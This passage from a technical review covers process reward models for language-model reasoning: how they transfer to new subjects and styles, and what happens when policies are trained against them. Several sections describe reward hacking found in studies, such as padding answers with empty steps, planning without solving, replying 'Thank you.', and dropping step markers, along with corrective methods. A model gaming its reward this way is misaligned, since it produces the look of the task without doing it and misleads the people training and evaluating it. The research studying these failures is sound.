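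It's less clear where that ability came from. Qwen2.5-72B was trained on a lot of code before it became a judge, so the mathematics labels may have taught it to look for errors while its knowledge of programming came from that earlier training. The code PRM may simply have been a weak baseline, and the quality of the labels may also have differed. The mathematics set included human labels, and Chen and colleagues kept a step only if several language models agreed on where the error was.

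Chen and colleagues also asked whether the mathematics PRM prefers the same kind of solution in mathematics and code. They ran each solution through a reference model and multiplied every weight in that model by its gradient, which roughly measures how much the weight matters for that text. Two solutions count as similar if the resulting vectors point in similar directions. The similarity between mathematics and code solutions was 26.75 on the paper's scale for unselected solutions, about 29 when the PRM had selected the solutions in only one subject, and 30.95 when it had selected them in both.

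They interpret this as a preference for similar reasoning patterns, and give one example in which a solution that reconsiders its earlier steps scores higher. But the PRM also selects correct solutions more often than chance, and correct solutions may resemble each other however they are chosen. Comparing randomly chosen correct solutions from the two subjects would help separate these explanations.

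In other subjects, judging by steps may have no advantage over judging the whole solution. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained PRMs and ORMs under the same conditions on questions from 14 subject areas. PRMs had their usual lead on mathematics alone, but across all 14 areas, PRMs and ORMs that output a score directly were about equally good. Among judges that write out an assessment first, the PRM was not competitive, while the ORM gave the most consistent gains of all the judges tested. The judges had trained on the same areas, so this wasn't a failure to transfer. Lee and colleagues partly blame the labels, which came from a language model instead of people. When they added artificial errors to the step labels in mathematics, the directly scoring PRM was particularly sensitive to them.

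### The same mathematics in a different style

Reasoning models write a long, exploratory chain of thought before they answer. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, EACL 2026) tested whether a PRM can help them with mathematics. The study used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had built for this subject, and covered three reasoning models and four standard mathematical models on three benchmarks.

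Here the PRM chose single steps rather than finished solutions. The model wrote five candidates for each step, each ending at a blank line, and the one the PRM scored highest was added to the solution. No model was trained on these scores, but the PRM chose many steps per problem, so its errors could accumulate.

For the standard models, accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. DeepSeekMath-7B went from 36% to 48% on the 500 MATH problems. For the reasoning models, accuracy fell in eight of nine combinations. Qwen3-8B dropped from 34% to 29.8% on MinervaMath, a set of scientific and mathematical questions. The exception was a reasoning model based on Llama, which rose from 24% to 41.5% on the competition problems of OlympiadBench. Dontsov and colleagues still call the failure on reasoning models consistent.

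Most of the drops were between one and five points, small enough that several could be chance. The lack of a gain is more striking. Limited room for improvement may explain part of it, but cannot explain why accuracy fell. On the 500 MATH problems, Qwen3-8B was right 74% of the time with one attempt, and at least one of four attempts was right 75% of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing among those four would have added only one point. For DeepSeekMath-7B the figures were 36% and 53%, which left much more room to improve.

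One of the problems, to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, shows how different the styles are. The standard model Mathstral-7B groups the numbers into 50 pairs, each worth −1, and answers −50 within a few lines. Qwen3-8B finds the same pairs, then tests the method on the first two, four and six terms, considers several other approaches, and returns to −50 before writing a tidy solution. Many of its steps are doubts, checks or abandoned ideas, which are hard to call correct or incorrect.

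Lee and colleagues describe a related weakness. Most PRMs learn from labels that stop at the first mistake, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too. A solution that contains a mistake but later corrects it can therefore get a low score even though its answer is right. Longer correct solutions are also more likely to be rejected. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it rejects about 18% of correct ten-step solutions and about 87% of correct hundred-step solutions.

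The PRM helped DeepSeekMath-7B, which had also been through reinforcement learning but had not learned to write long chains of thought. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the cause may be long chains of thought rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the PRM responds to

To find out what goes wrong, Dontsov and colleagues examined the inside of the PRM in two ways. They first tried to predict its scores from the activity in each of its 28 layers, using a linear formula and 12,000 steps from each model. For steps from standard models, the early layers contained almost no information about the score, and predictions improved only in the second half of the network. For steps from reasoning models, the formula explained more than 60% of the variation in scores at the second layer. Early layers mostly process surface properties of text, so the scores of reasoning models' steps seem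 to depend on those properties.

The second method used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Here the dictionary for each layer had 32,768 features, of which about 60 were active at a time.

Dontsov and colleagues compared the average activity of each feature in layer 15 on text from reasoning models with its average activity on text from standard models. They divided the first average by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means equal activity. Their threshold was 0.7, which means the feature is more than twice as active on reasoning models' text. Fifty features passed the threshold in most of 72 comparisons and had statistical support in 36 others. Ten of these responded to mathematical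 content, such as equations or the word "remainder". The other 40 responded to blank space, punctuation, special characters and similar formatting.

The paper's figure of 80% is the share of these 50 features that respond to formatting, not the share of the PRM's judgement that rests on it. The 50 features are a tiny part of the dictionary, and the researchers selected them because they distinguish two kinds of text that look different on the page, so many would respond to formatting even in an excellent judge. A better test would be to switch off the 40 formatting features and see whether the PRM's choices improve. The results from the early layers are more direct evidence because they concern the scores themselves, but a score can be predictable from surface properties and still be right. The study also covers only one PRM.

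### Step scores from answer labels alone

An implicit PRM gets its step scores without any step labels. (The survey by Zheng and colleagues uses the term for several methods of this kind, of which the one described here is the best known.) The method starts with two copies of a language model and trains one of them. The score of each token compares the probabilities that the two copies give it:

token score = β × log(probability in the trained copy / probability in the original copy),

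where β is a constant. Adding up the token scores gives a score for the whole solution, which a standard function converts into a probability that the answer is right. Training adjusts the copy until these probabilities match the known results. To score a single step, the developer adds up only the tokens in that step.

Training constrains only the total score, so the scores for individual steps can be wrong. Suppose a correct solution has three steps and a total score of 1.5, which converts to a probability of 82%. The steps could score 0.5 each, or they could score 3, −1 and −0.5. Both sets of scores fit the answer label equally well, but the second marks two correct steps as harmful. If correct solutions in the training data tend to share a layout, much of the score could end up on the tokens that produce it.

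*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier analyses, by Lin and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues, that found this weakness in reward models built from the same ratio of probabilities. Such models can generalise worse than models with a separate output for the score, and may rely heavily on superficial cues in the wording.

Gao and colleagues ran their own tests of implicit PRMs on mathematics. They trained the judges on solutions whose steps are labeled with tags such as "assess", "advance" and "verify". In one test, the judges chose among new solutions in the same format. In the other, they had to find the first mistake in the ProcessBench solutions, which have no such tags. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a variant on answer labels that applies the label at every point in the solution, not only to the total, so that it learns to predict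 from the text so far whether the answer will be right.

| Base model | Choosing solutions: implicit PRM | Choosing solutions: variant | Finding mistakes: implicit PRM | Finding mistakes: variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |

The first pair of columns shows the percentage of right answers, and the second pair shows a combined accuracy score (F1) out of 100. With three of the four base models, the two judges chose solutions almost equally well, but the implicit PRM was clearly worse at finding mistakes. The gap was nearly 14 points for the smallest Qwen model and 3.4 points for the largest, so it may be smaller for larger models.

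Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to the change of format. That is plausible, but the two tests also require different things of the judge. To choose a solution, the judge needs only a good total score, but to find a mistake it needs good scores for single steps, which are poorly constrained even in the familiar format. Having the judges find mistakes in tagged solutions would show how much of the gap comes from the format. The results do show that the answer labels are not the problem, because the better variant used the same kind of label.

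### Subject and style are separate shifts

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the material in each study was new in a different way. Chen and colleagues changed the subject from mathematics to code, and their PRM remained useful. Dontsov and colleagues kept the subject but changed the style of the solutions, and their PRM stopped helping. Lightman and colleagues changed the subject somewhat but kept the style, which fits the good results on the exams. A PRM may learn something about errors that applies in several subjects but still depend on solutions that resemble those it was trained on.

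QwQ-32B-Preview, the third model in Chen and colleagues' experiment, is a partial exception. It is a reasoning model, and both PRMs improved on its single attempts. But the mathematics PRM beat majority vote by only 1.1 points, compared with 4.6 for the smaller of the two standard models. Chen and colleagues also used their PRM just once, to choose among finished attempts, where a bad score for one passage may not matter, while Dontsov and colleagues used theirs to steer every step.

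*Reward Under Attack* found that rewording a correct solution barely changes the grade a PRM gives it, although the same PRMs often miss deliberately corrupted logic. Rewording keeps the order of the argument, whereas a reasoning model adds doubts, dead ends and corrections, so the structure of a text may affect its grade more than its vocabulary does.

If style is the problem, developers can train judges on the new style. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one such judge, ReasonFlux, which is trained on the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce. It combines scores for single steps with a score for the overall strategy, so one abandoned idea need not give the whole solution a low score.

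A cleaner experiment would vary subject and style independently. Researchers could take short, direct solutions to mathematics and code problems, have a model rewrite each one as exploratory reasoning with the same answer, and score all four groups with a single PRM. None of the studies above did this, so the evidence for distinguishing the two shifts comes from comparisons between different judges, models and selection procedures.

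### Why a good selector can be a bad teacher

A PRM that transfers well can still teach a policy a skill that doesn't transfer. In the quadratic equations example, suppose a PRM scores correct factoring solutions 0.9, correct solutions by the quadratic formula 0.7, and wrong solutions 0.2. Used as a selector, it always picks a correct solution if there is one. On x² − 5x + 6 = 0, it picks a correct factoring solution. On x² − 5x + 5 = 0, where factoring into whole numbers fails, it picks a correct formula solution, because the factoring attempts are wrong and score 0.2.

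Suppose a trainer uses the same scores as rewards in GRPO. The policy makes four correct attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0, three by factoring and one with the formula. The average reward is 0.85, and the formula attempt scores 0.15 below it, so training makes the policy use the formula less often even though the answer was right. When the policy is later given x² − 5x + 5 = 0, it may no longer write the solution that the PRM would have picked. Selection only requires right solutions to score above wrong ones, but training is also affected by score differences among right solutions. These differences could include the preference for certain reasoning patterns that Chen and colleagues suspect.

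How well a judge chooses solutions is also a poor guide to how well it scores single steps. Gao and colleagues trained their judge with more weight on either the later or the earlier parts of solutions. With Qwen3-0.6B, weighting the later parts gave the best choices on the 500 MATH problems (46.5% right, against 43.1% when weighting the earlier parts) but worse scores for finding mistakes (37.2 against 40.1). A trainer who picks a judge by how well it chooses solutions may therefore get one that is worse at assigning credit to steps.

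PRM errors that rarely matter in selection can matter more in training. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because their training data contain more correct steps than incorrect ones. In a small pool of candidates, a correct solution may still score higher. But *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes how larger searches, even without policy training, are more likely to reach unfamiliar partial solutions that the PRM overrates. A policy trained against a PRM has a similar incentive to find such solutions, and it retains that tendency after training.

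A policy may transfer well even if the PRM used to train it does not. For example, a PRM that cannot score exploratory reasoning might still give accurate rewards throughout training if the policy writes short, direct solutions to familiar problems. The trained policy may then solve new problems whose solutions the PRM would misjudge.

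## Training a model against a step judge

Comparisons of models trained against step judges with models trained on final answers have had mixed results. When training against a step judge failed, it usually failed on the training problems themselves, which suggests reward hacking rather than poor transfer.

### Step rewards compared with answer rewards

Uesato and colleagues made an early comparison of step and outcome feedback on the school word problems of GSM8K. Their models got about the same share of final answers right with either kind, and outcome feedback took less labelling. But to get correct steps as well, they needed either step feedback or a reward model whose scores resembled it. An ORM, though trained only on final answers, could serve as that reward model because its scores agreed well with human step labels. Their best results cut the share of right answers that rested on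 faulty reasoning from 14.0%, the previous best, to 3.4%.

Step rewards can also make a large difference to the accuracy of a very small model. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, solved 63.73% of GSM8K test problems after GRPO training with step rewards alone, compared with 53.75% after training with outcome rewards alone. When the two were mixed, accuracy mostly rose with the weight given to step rewards, but the mixture that gave them only 10% of the weight did worse than outcome rewards alone. The two signals may have conflicted, or the result may be due to chance. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the ten-point gap is not evidence about transfer.

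Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, had no success with step rewards. They wanted models to answer a question only if the answer follows from the given facts. In one set of puzzles, the model must work out a dish's price from a chain of linear equations, and in the other, it must decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of if-then rules. About half the puzzles have no valid derivation.

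The researchers tried splitting the reasoning at sentence ends, at line breaks and at explicit tags. The rewards came from a language model judge, a rule that checked intermediate values, and a measure of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods produced a useful learning signal on either set of puzzles for any of the three models, which had 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

No figures were reported for these attempts, and the puzzles were hard to learn with any reward. After GRPO with outcome rewards, all three models answered "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which is the correct answer half the time. Adding a correct solution to each group of the model's attempts worked much better and raised one model's accuracy to 99.3%. The models may have produced too few good attempts for any reward to reinforce.

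Liu and colleagues also call step rewards "highly task-specific". They mean that a plausible reward for linear equations looks very different from one for logic, so a developer would have to design each separately. They did not measure whether a policy trained with step rewards on one kind of puzzle fails on the other.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, general reasoning has no obvious division into small steps. Second, judging whether a step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Third, a trained judge inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining the judge takes extra computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding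 searches.

### How empty steps earned 146 points

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented this kind of reward hacking in detail in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a second network to predict future rewards. A right answer earned 5 points, and each step also earned its PRM score, a number between 0 and 1.

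One problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, .... The trained model began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula". The PRM scored these steps 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, although none of them contains any mathematics. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji, and even "nothing" scored 0.13. The whole response earned 146.42 points, as many as 29 correct answers would earn.

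Padding increases the reward because every extra step with a positive score raises the total. The PRM's training labels may explain why padding scored well. Gao and colleagues counted a step as correct if another model reached the right answer from it in at least one of eight attempts. An empty line rarely prevents that model from solving the problem, so it usually gets the same label as a useful step.

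The table shows how different rewards affected accuracy on MATH, when the model always writes its most likely next token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and ORM score | 30.6% |
| Right answers and PRM scores | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
| Right answers and normalised PRM scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
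| Right answers and PRM scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and PRM scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers and PRM scores with both | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model (ORM) made no difference, probably because it only estimates whether the answer was right, which was already known during training. Training on plain process reward model (PRM) scores left the model far worse than before, and normalising the scores only delayed the decline.

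### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues designed two corrections, Clip and Delta, to stop the padding. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and changes any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.5 gets −0.3. No step can get a positive reward, so padding cannot raise the total.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no PRM reward because the answer check covers it. This looks like a potential-based bonus with the sign reversed, since that bonus gives a step the score after it minus the score before it.

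The reversal matters because the trainer reinforces a step according to all the rewards from that step onwards. Suppose a solution has four steps, the PRM scores the first three 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the potential is 0.5 before the first step. The table leaves out the reward for the answer and uses no discounting.

| Step | Delta reward | Delta total from this step on | Potential-based bonus | Potential-based total from this step on |
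|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | −0.8 |

With the potential-based bonus, the total from step 2 onwards is −0.9 whichever second step the policy writes. With Delta, the total equals the second step's own score, so it is 0.6 here and would be 0.8 for a step scoring 0.8. Delta therefore favours steps the PRM scores highly, and the shaping theorem does not cover it. However, it does stop later padding from adding to a step's total.

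This difference could affect transfer. In the earlier quadratic equations example, the PRM scored correct solutions 0.9 if they used factoring and 0.7 if they used the formula. If single steps had the same scores, Delta would favour factoring even when both methods gave the right answer. Clip with a threshold of 0.7 or lower would give both methods 0, so only the answer reward could favour one over the other. A threshold that treats all reasonably good steps alike therefore gives some protection against training the policy to rely on whichever method the judge scores highest.

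Gao and colleagues trained six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using Clip and Delta together. When the models sampled their answers, accuracy on MATH was 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than after training on right answers alone. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts changed by less than half a point. That share might have fallen if the step rewards had removed useful alternative methods. But the models were tested only on MATH and GSM8K, which are close to the training problems, so they had little need for unusual methods.

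### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the hacking to how trainers combine step scores. Their method, PURE, credits each step with the lowest score from that point onwards, instead of the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Developers already use this lowest-score rule to choose among finished solutions, and PURE applies it to training.

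Suppose a solution has two planning steps, then a calculation error, then a conclusion based on the wrong result. The judge gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong, as the PRM in this experiment did.

| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a plan | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Adds detail to the plan | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Calculates, with a mistake | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
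| Draws a conclusion | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

If we ignore the baseline that trainers usually subtract, summing the scores makes both planning steps more likely and both solution steps less likely. Repeated over many failed attempts, this teaches the policy to plan and never calculate. Using the lowest score instead makes every step up to the mistake less likely, and the step after it is neither rewarded nor penalized.

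In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that grows as the score falls. With Cheng and colleagues' setting, the mistake in this example gets about 95% of the weight. The trainer can then add up the weighted scores as usual, with no other changes to the code.

Scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step reduces the incentive to avoid calculating but does not remove it. Summing the step scores gives 8 points to a response with ten planning steps at 0.8 each, and 2.9 to a complete correct solution with steps scored 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. Taking the lowest score gives the planning response 0.8 and the correct solution 0.6. The planning response still scores higher, but its lead is much smaller and no longer grows with every added step. The lowest-score rule also favours responses with few steps, since each step is another chance of a low score.

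In the experiments, the PRM learned from the human labels in PRM800K, and the policy trained on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25, even when the trainer also rewarded right answers. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With the lowest-score rule, training remained stable for more than 200 updates.

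### Hacks that the lowest score did not stop

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways their policies gamed the PRM. One was to plan without solving. When asked to add three trigonometric terms, a model listed seven stages of identities to apply but never put in a number.

In another hack, the model wrote its whole solution as a single step. The PRM scored the text between blank lines, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. It did this because the baseline subtracted an average score per step, which put solutions with more steps at a disadvantage. The researchers fixed this by computing the baseline over tokens and dividing by a fixed maximum length. Normalising step rewards in GRPO can create a similar bias, as the earlier example with two equally good solutions showed.

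The third hack was to write no solution at all. The model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday", or gave an empty response. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when nothing follows. Because the response has only one step, its lowest step score is also high.

This last hack appeared in every run that relied on the PRM alone, even with the lowest-score rule. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, it began at update 270, when the share of right answers fell sharply while the PRM reward kept rising. Checking the final answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to prevent it.

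Answer checks also have weaknesses. In a run that combined both rewards but doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed at update 365. A few updates earlier, the model had begun to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, so they received full scores from the answer check. The PRM did not detect the problem either, probably because its training data contained no similar responses. Withholding the reward from repetitive responses hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

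The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks after training with the lowest-score rule.

| Base model | Before training | Step rewards | Answer rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The 49.3% seems to be an arithmetic error, because the five scores behind it average 48.3%, the same as for answer rewards. The model trained with both rewards averages 53.3%, but most of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions. It got 82.5% of them right, while the other two models each got 60.0%. Without AMC23, it leads each of them by only 0.6 points. For the other two base models, the advantage of using both rewards over answer rewards alone is spread across more of the benchmarks.

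All these figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they overstate the final performance of runs that later collapsed. By this measure, step rewards alone did about as well as answer rewards. Training with step scores took only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on the 500 MATH problems.

### Step markers that disappeared

A policy can also avoid step supervision by changing where its steps begin and end. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. A judge with access to a reference solution scored the model's progress at each step. The trainer split responses into steps at the marker "###", which the model normally puts between steps and which appeared in 98.3% of its responses. After training with step rewards, many responses contained one marker or none.

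Xiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the length limit. Responses that ran past the limit received no reward, and in a run without this rule the markers remained. But that run used a different version of the model, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

The reward formula may have contributed. Each step's advantage is its score minus the previous step's score, which has the same sign as a potential-based bonus. The first step's advantage is its score minus the full solution's score. If the scores rise from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75, the first step gets −0.5 and the other two get +0.25 each. If the model writes the same solution without step markers, it counts as one step and gets 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Training therefore discourages the first step of a solution that improves later, unless the whole solution is written as one step.

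Whatever the cause, the loss of the markers undermines the method, because a response that counts as a single step gets no step supervision. The policy still improved on competition problems outside its training set. The episode supports DeepSeek's first objection to PRMs, because it shows that even if a trainer starts with a sensible way to divide the text, the policy may stop writing text that fits it.

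### Letting the answer check decide when step scores count

Two methods from 2026 keep the step scores but limit their influence when the answer check provides a useful signal. *VeriGate* addresses a weakness of GRPO. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Before training, every attempt failed on 45.6% of MATH problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and on 82.9% of a harder set.

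When a group contains both right and wrong answers, *VeriGate* uses ordinary GRPO without the PRM. When all the answers are wrong, each step's credit is the sum of its PRM score and those of all later steps, normalised within the group. PRM errors can therefore affect training only on problems where the policy would otherwise have learned nothing.

*VeriGate* proves that the advantages stay the same if this credit rises by the same amount or factor for every step in the group. The proof does not cover padding an attempt with extra steps. Suppose two wrong attempts have three and six steps, each scored 0.8. The first step of the short attempt gets a credit of 2.4, which is the group average, so its advantage is zero. The first step of the long attempt gets 4.8 and is reinforced. The gate must therefore provide most of the protection against padding.

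The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fit that reading. The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores multiplied into one reward per attempt | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Ordinary GRPO with answer rewards averaged 24.8%, so both ways of using the PRM hurt performance without the gate and helped somewhat with it. The advertised gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model are averages of relative improvements; the gains in percentage points are about 3.0 and 1.6. A variant of GRPO that corrects a known bias and uses no PRM reached 26.6% with the smaller model, so the step scores may contribute even less than these gains suggest.

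*VeriGate* also shows how a second PRM can expose reward hacking. On a set of hard problems, a policy trained on one PRM's scores alone averaged 0.51 from that PRM but only 0.03 from an independent one. The policy trained with the gate averaged 0.20 from the first and 0.14 from the second. Both policies answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so the gated policy's higher score from the independent PRM did not mean more correct answers.

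In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) use step scores on every problem but adjust them for wrong answers. Their method, PROGRS, combines the step scores into one score per attempt. It then reduces each wrong attempt's score by the average score of all the wrong attempts at that problem, while right answers keep their full scores. In their example, a fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736 and the average was 0.643, so it kept a bonus of only 0.093.

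Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on the hardest MATH problems. On the 500 MATH test problems, PROGRS reached 74.9%, compared with 68.4% for outcome rewards with the same number of attempts per problem. When PROGRS used the raw step scores, without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 67.8%, slightly below outcome rewards alone.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged. That would be true if it applied to all attempts, but it applies only to the wrong ones. It therefore also widens the gap between right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which works like a larger reward for right answers and may account for part of the improvement.

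### Reward hacking or failure to transfer

The collapses described here are reward hacking. Accuracy fell on the kinds of problems the policy was training on, and in several runs the PRM's score rose at the same time.

Only the runs that went well can provide evidence about transfer. The scores from Cheng and colleagues allow a rough check, because the policies trained on MATH problems, while four of the five benchmarks come from other sources. If step rewards harmed transfer, their results relative to answer rewards should be worse on those four benchmarks than on MATH.

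| Base model | Step rewards minus answer rewards on MATH | The same difference on the other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.6 points | +2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +2.4 points | −0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +1.0 points | −0.7 points |

Two of the three models show the pattern expected if the training harmed transfer, and the third shows the opposite. The negative differences are small enough that a few questions on the shorter tests could account for them.

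The results for PROGRS are also mixed. With the smaller model and given the same number of attempts, it beat outcome rewards on four of the five benchmarks other than MATH. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it beat the best outcome-only result by 4.2 points on MATH but trailed by 9 points on AMC23. It was also ahead on two other benchmarks, so these results do not show a general failure on new problems either.

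*ExpRL* offers a stronger test because its step judge prescribes a path to the solution. It picks two to six checkpoints from the reference solution and scores each step by whether it advances towards them. A step that takes a different approach counts only if it explicitly supports the same intermediate claims. This is similar to the reward in the quadratic example that gave points for factoring but none for using the formula.

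Xiang and colleagues compared this reward with a graded score for the whole solution and with ordinary answer rewards. They then trained all the models further on answers alone. The figures are averages over four sets of competition problems that the models had not trained on.

| First stage of training | After the first stage | After further training on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards | 44.0% | 48.2% |
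| Graded score for the whole solution | 46.4% | 51.9% |
| Step rewards | 46.6% | 51.3% |

The step rewards did not hurt performance on new problems. After the first stage, the model trained on them also solved slightly more problems at least once in 16 attempts than the model trained on answers (70.3% against 69.0%). But each training problem had its own reference solution, so the rewarded steps varied, and the model could not earn its rewards by learning one fixed way to break problems down, as it could if the judge rewarded factoring on every training equation.

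None of these experiments used test problems that require a different breakdown into steps from the one rewarded in training. Most of the judges also gave credit for any step they rated as correct, not just steps on a fixed list, so these experiments are a weak test of the original worry.

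## Rewarding progress instead of prescribed steps

A trainer can reward any step that makes a right answer more likely, whatever method it belongs to, rather than only steps on an approved list. This is the strongest reply to the worry that step rewards tie a skill to one way of breaking down a problem. But how likely a right answer is depends on which model finishes the solution, and that model may be unable to finish one that uses an unfamiliar method.

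### Measuring progress with a second model

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward a step for its progress, which is a model's success rate after the step minus its success rate before it. They call this model the prover policy, or μ, and the policy in training π. They estimate the prover's success rate from repeated completions, as in automatic step labelling. If the prover solves a problem 40% of the time from the start and 70% of the time after the first step, that step earns 0.3. A step into a dead end earns a negative reward.

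In reinforcement learning, this difference is called the step's advantage under the prover, written A^μ(s, a), where s is the problem with the text so far and a is the new step. Running the prover after every step of every attempt would be slow, so Setlur and colleagues train a model, called a process advantage verifier (PAV), to predict success rates and take the differences. For each base model, they trained it on more than 300,000 partial solutions, estimating each success rate from 20 completions.

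The progress reward comes on top of the reward for the answer. Each step gets the credit

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a),

where Q^π(s, a) is the chance that the policy itself reaches the right answer after this step, and α sets the weight of progress.

Rewarding the change in a prover's success rate avoids giving credit to steps that make no progress. Suppose a capable prover succeeds 90% of the time both before and after a line that merely restates the question. The line gets a reward of 0 if the trainer uses the change, but 0.9 if the trainer uses the success rate itself. When Setlur and colleagues used the success rate itself, the policy learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and training got stuck there.

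### Which provers are informative

The obvious prover is the policy itself, but its advantages add nothing to outcome training. Its advantage is A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), where V^π(s) is its chance of success before the step. The credit then becomes

Q^π(s, a) + αA^π(s, a) = (1 + α)Q^π(s, a) − αV^π(s).

The last term is the same for every step the policy could take from s, so on average it has no effect on training. The rest is the credit from outcome training multiplied by 1 + α, which acts like a larger learning rate.

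A very strong prover is no better, because it can recover from almost any step. Setlur and colleagues build provers of different strengths by giving a model K attempts and counting a success if any attempt is right. A success rate of q then becomes 1 − (1 − q)^K. For example, one step might leave the model with a 30% chance of success and another with 10%.

| Prover | Success after the better step | Success after the worse step | Difference |
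|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A very weak prover fails after either step, so its difference is also close to zero. In searches with a 2-billion-parameter model, the best-of-4 prover did better than the best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers.

Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the policy improves in one small update, assuming exact success rates. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the policy tends to take, and falls if the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite orders. A high bound doesn't require the prover to be the better problem solver, so a weak model can help train a stronger one.

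### Gains on MATH

The main experiments trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH problems. Progress rewards raised accuracy by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, in both cases over 7% more than outcome rewards alone. Training with progress rewards matched the accuracy of outcome training in about a sixth as many updates. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, although both overtook it within a few updates.

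Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. It is more relevant to transfer because it can reveal methods the model still uses occasionally. For the smaller model, Pass@N was over 7% higher with progress rewards than with outcome rewards at every N up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained only on outcome rewards solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model did before reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards had apparently made some useful solutions rarer, which is the harm critics expect from step rewards.

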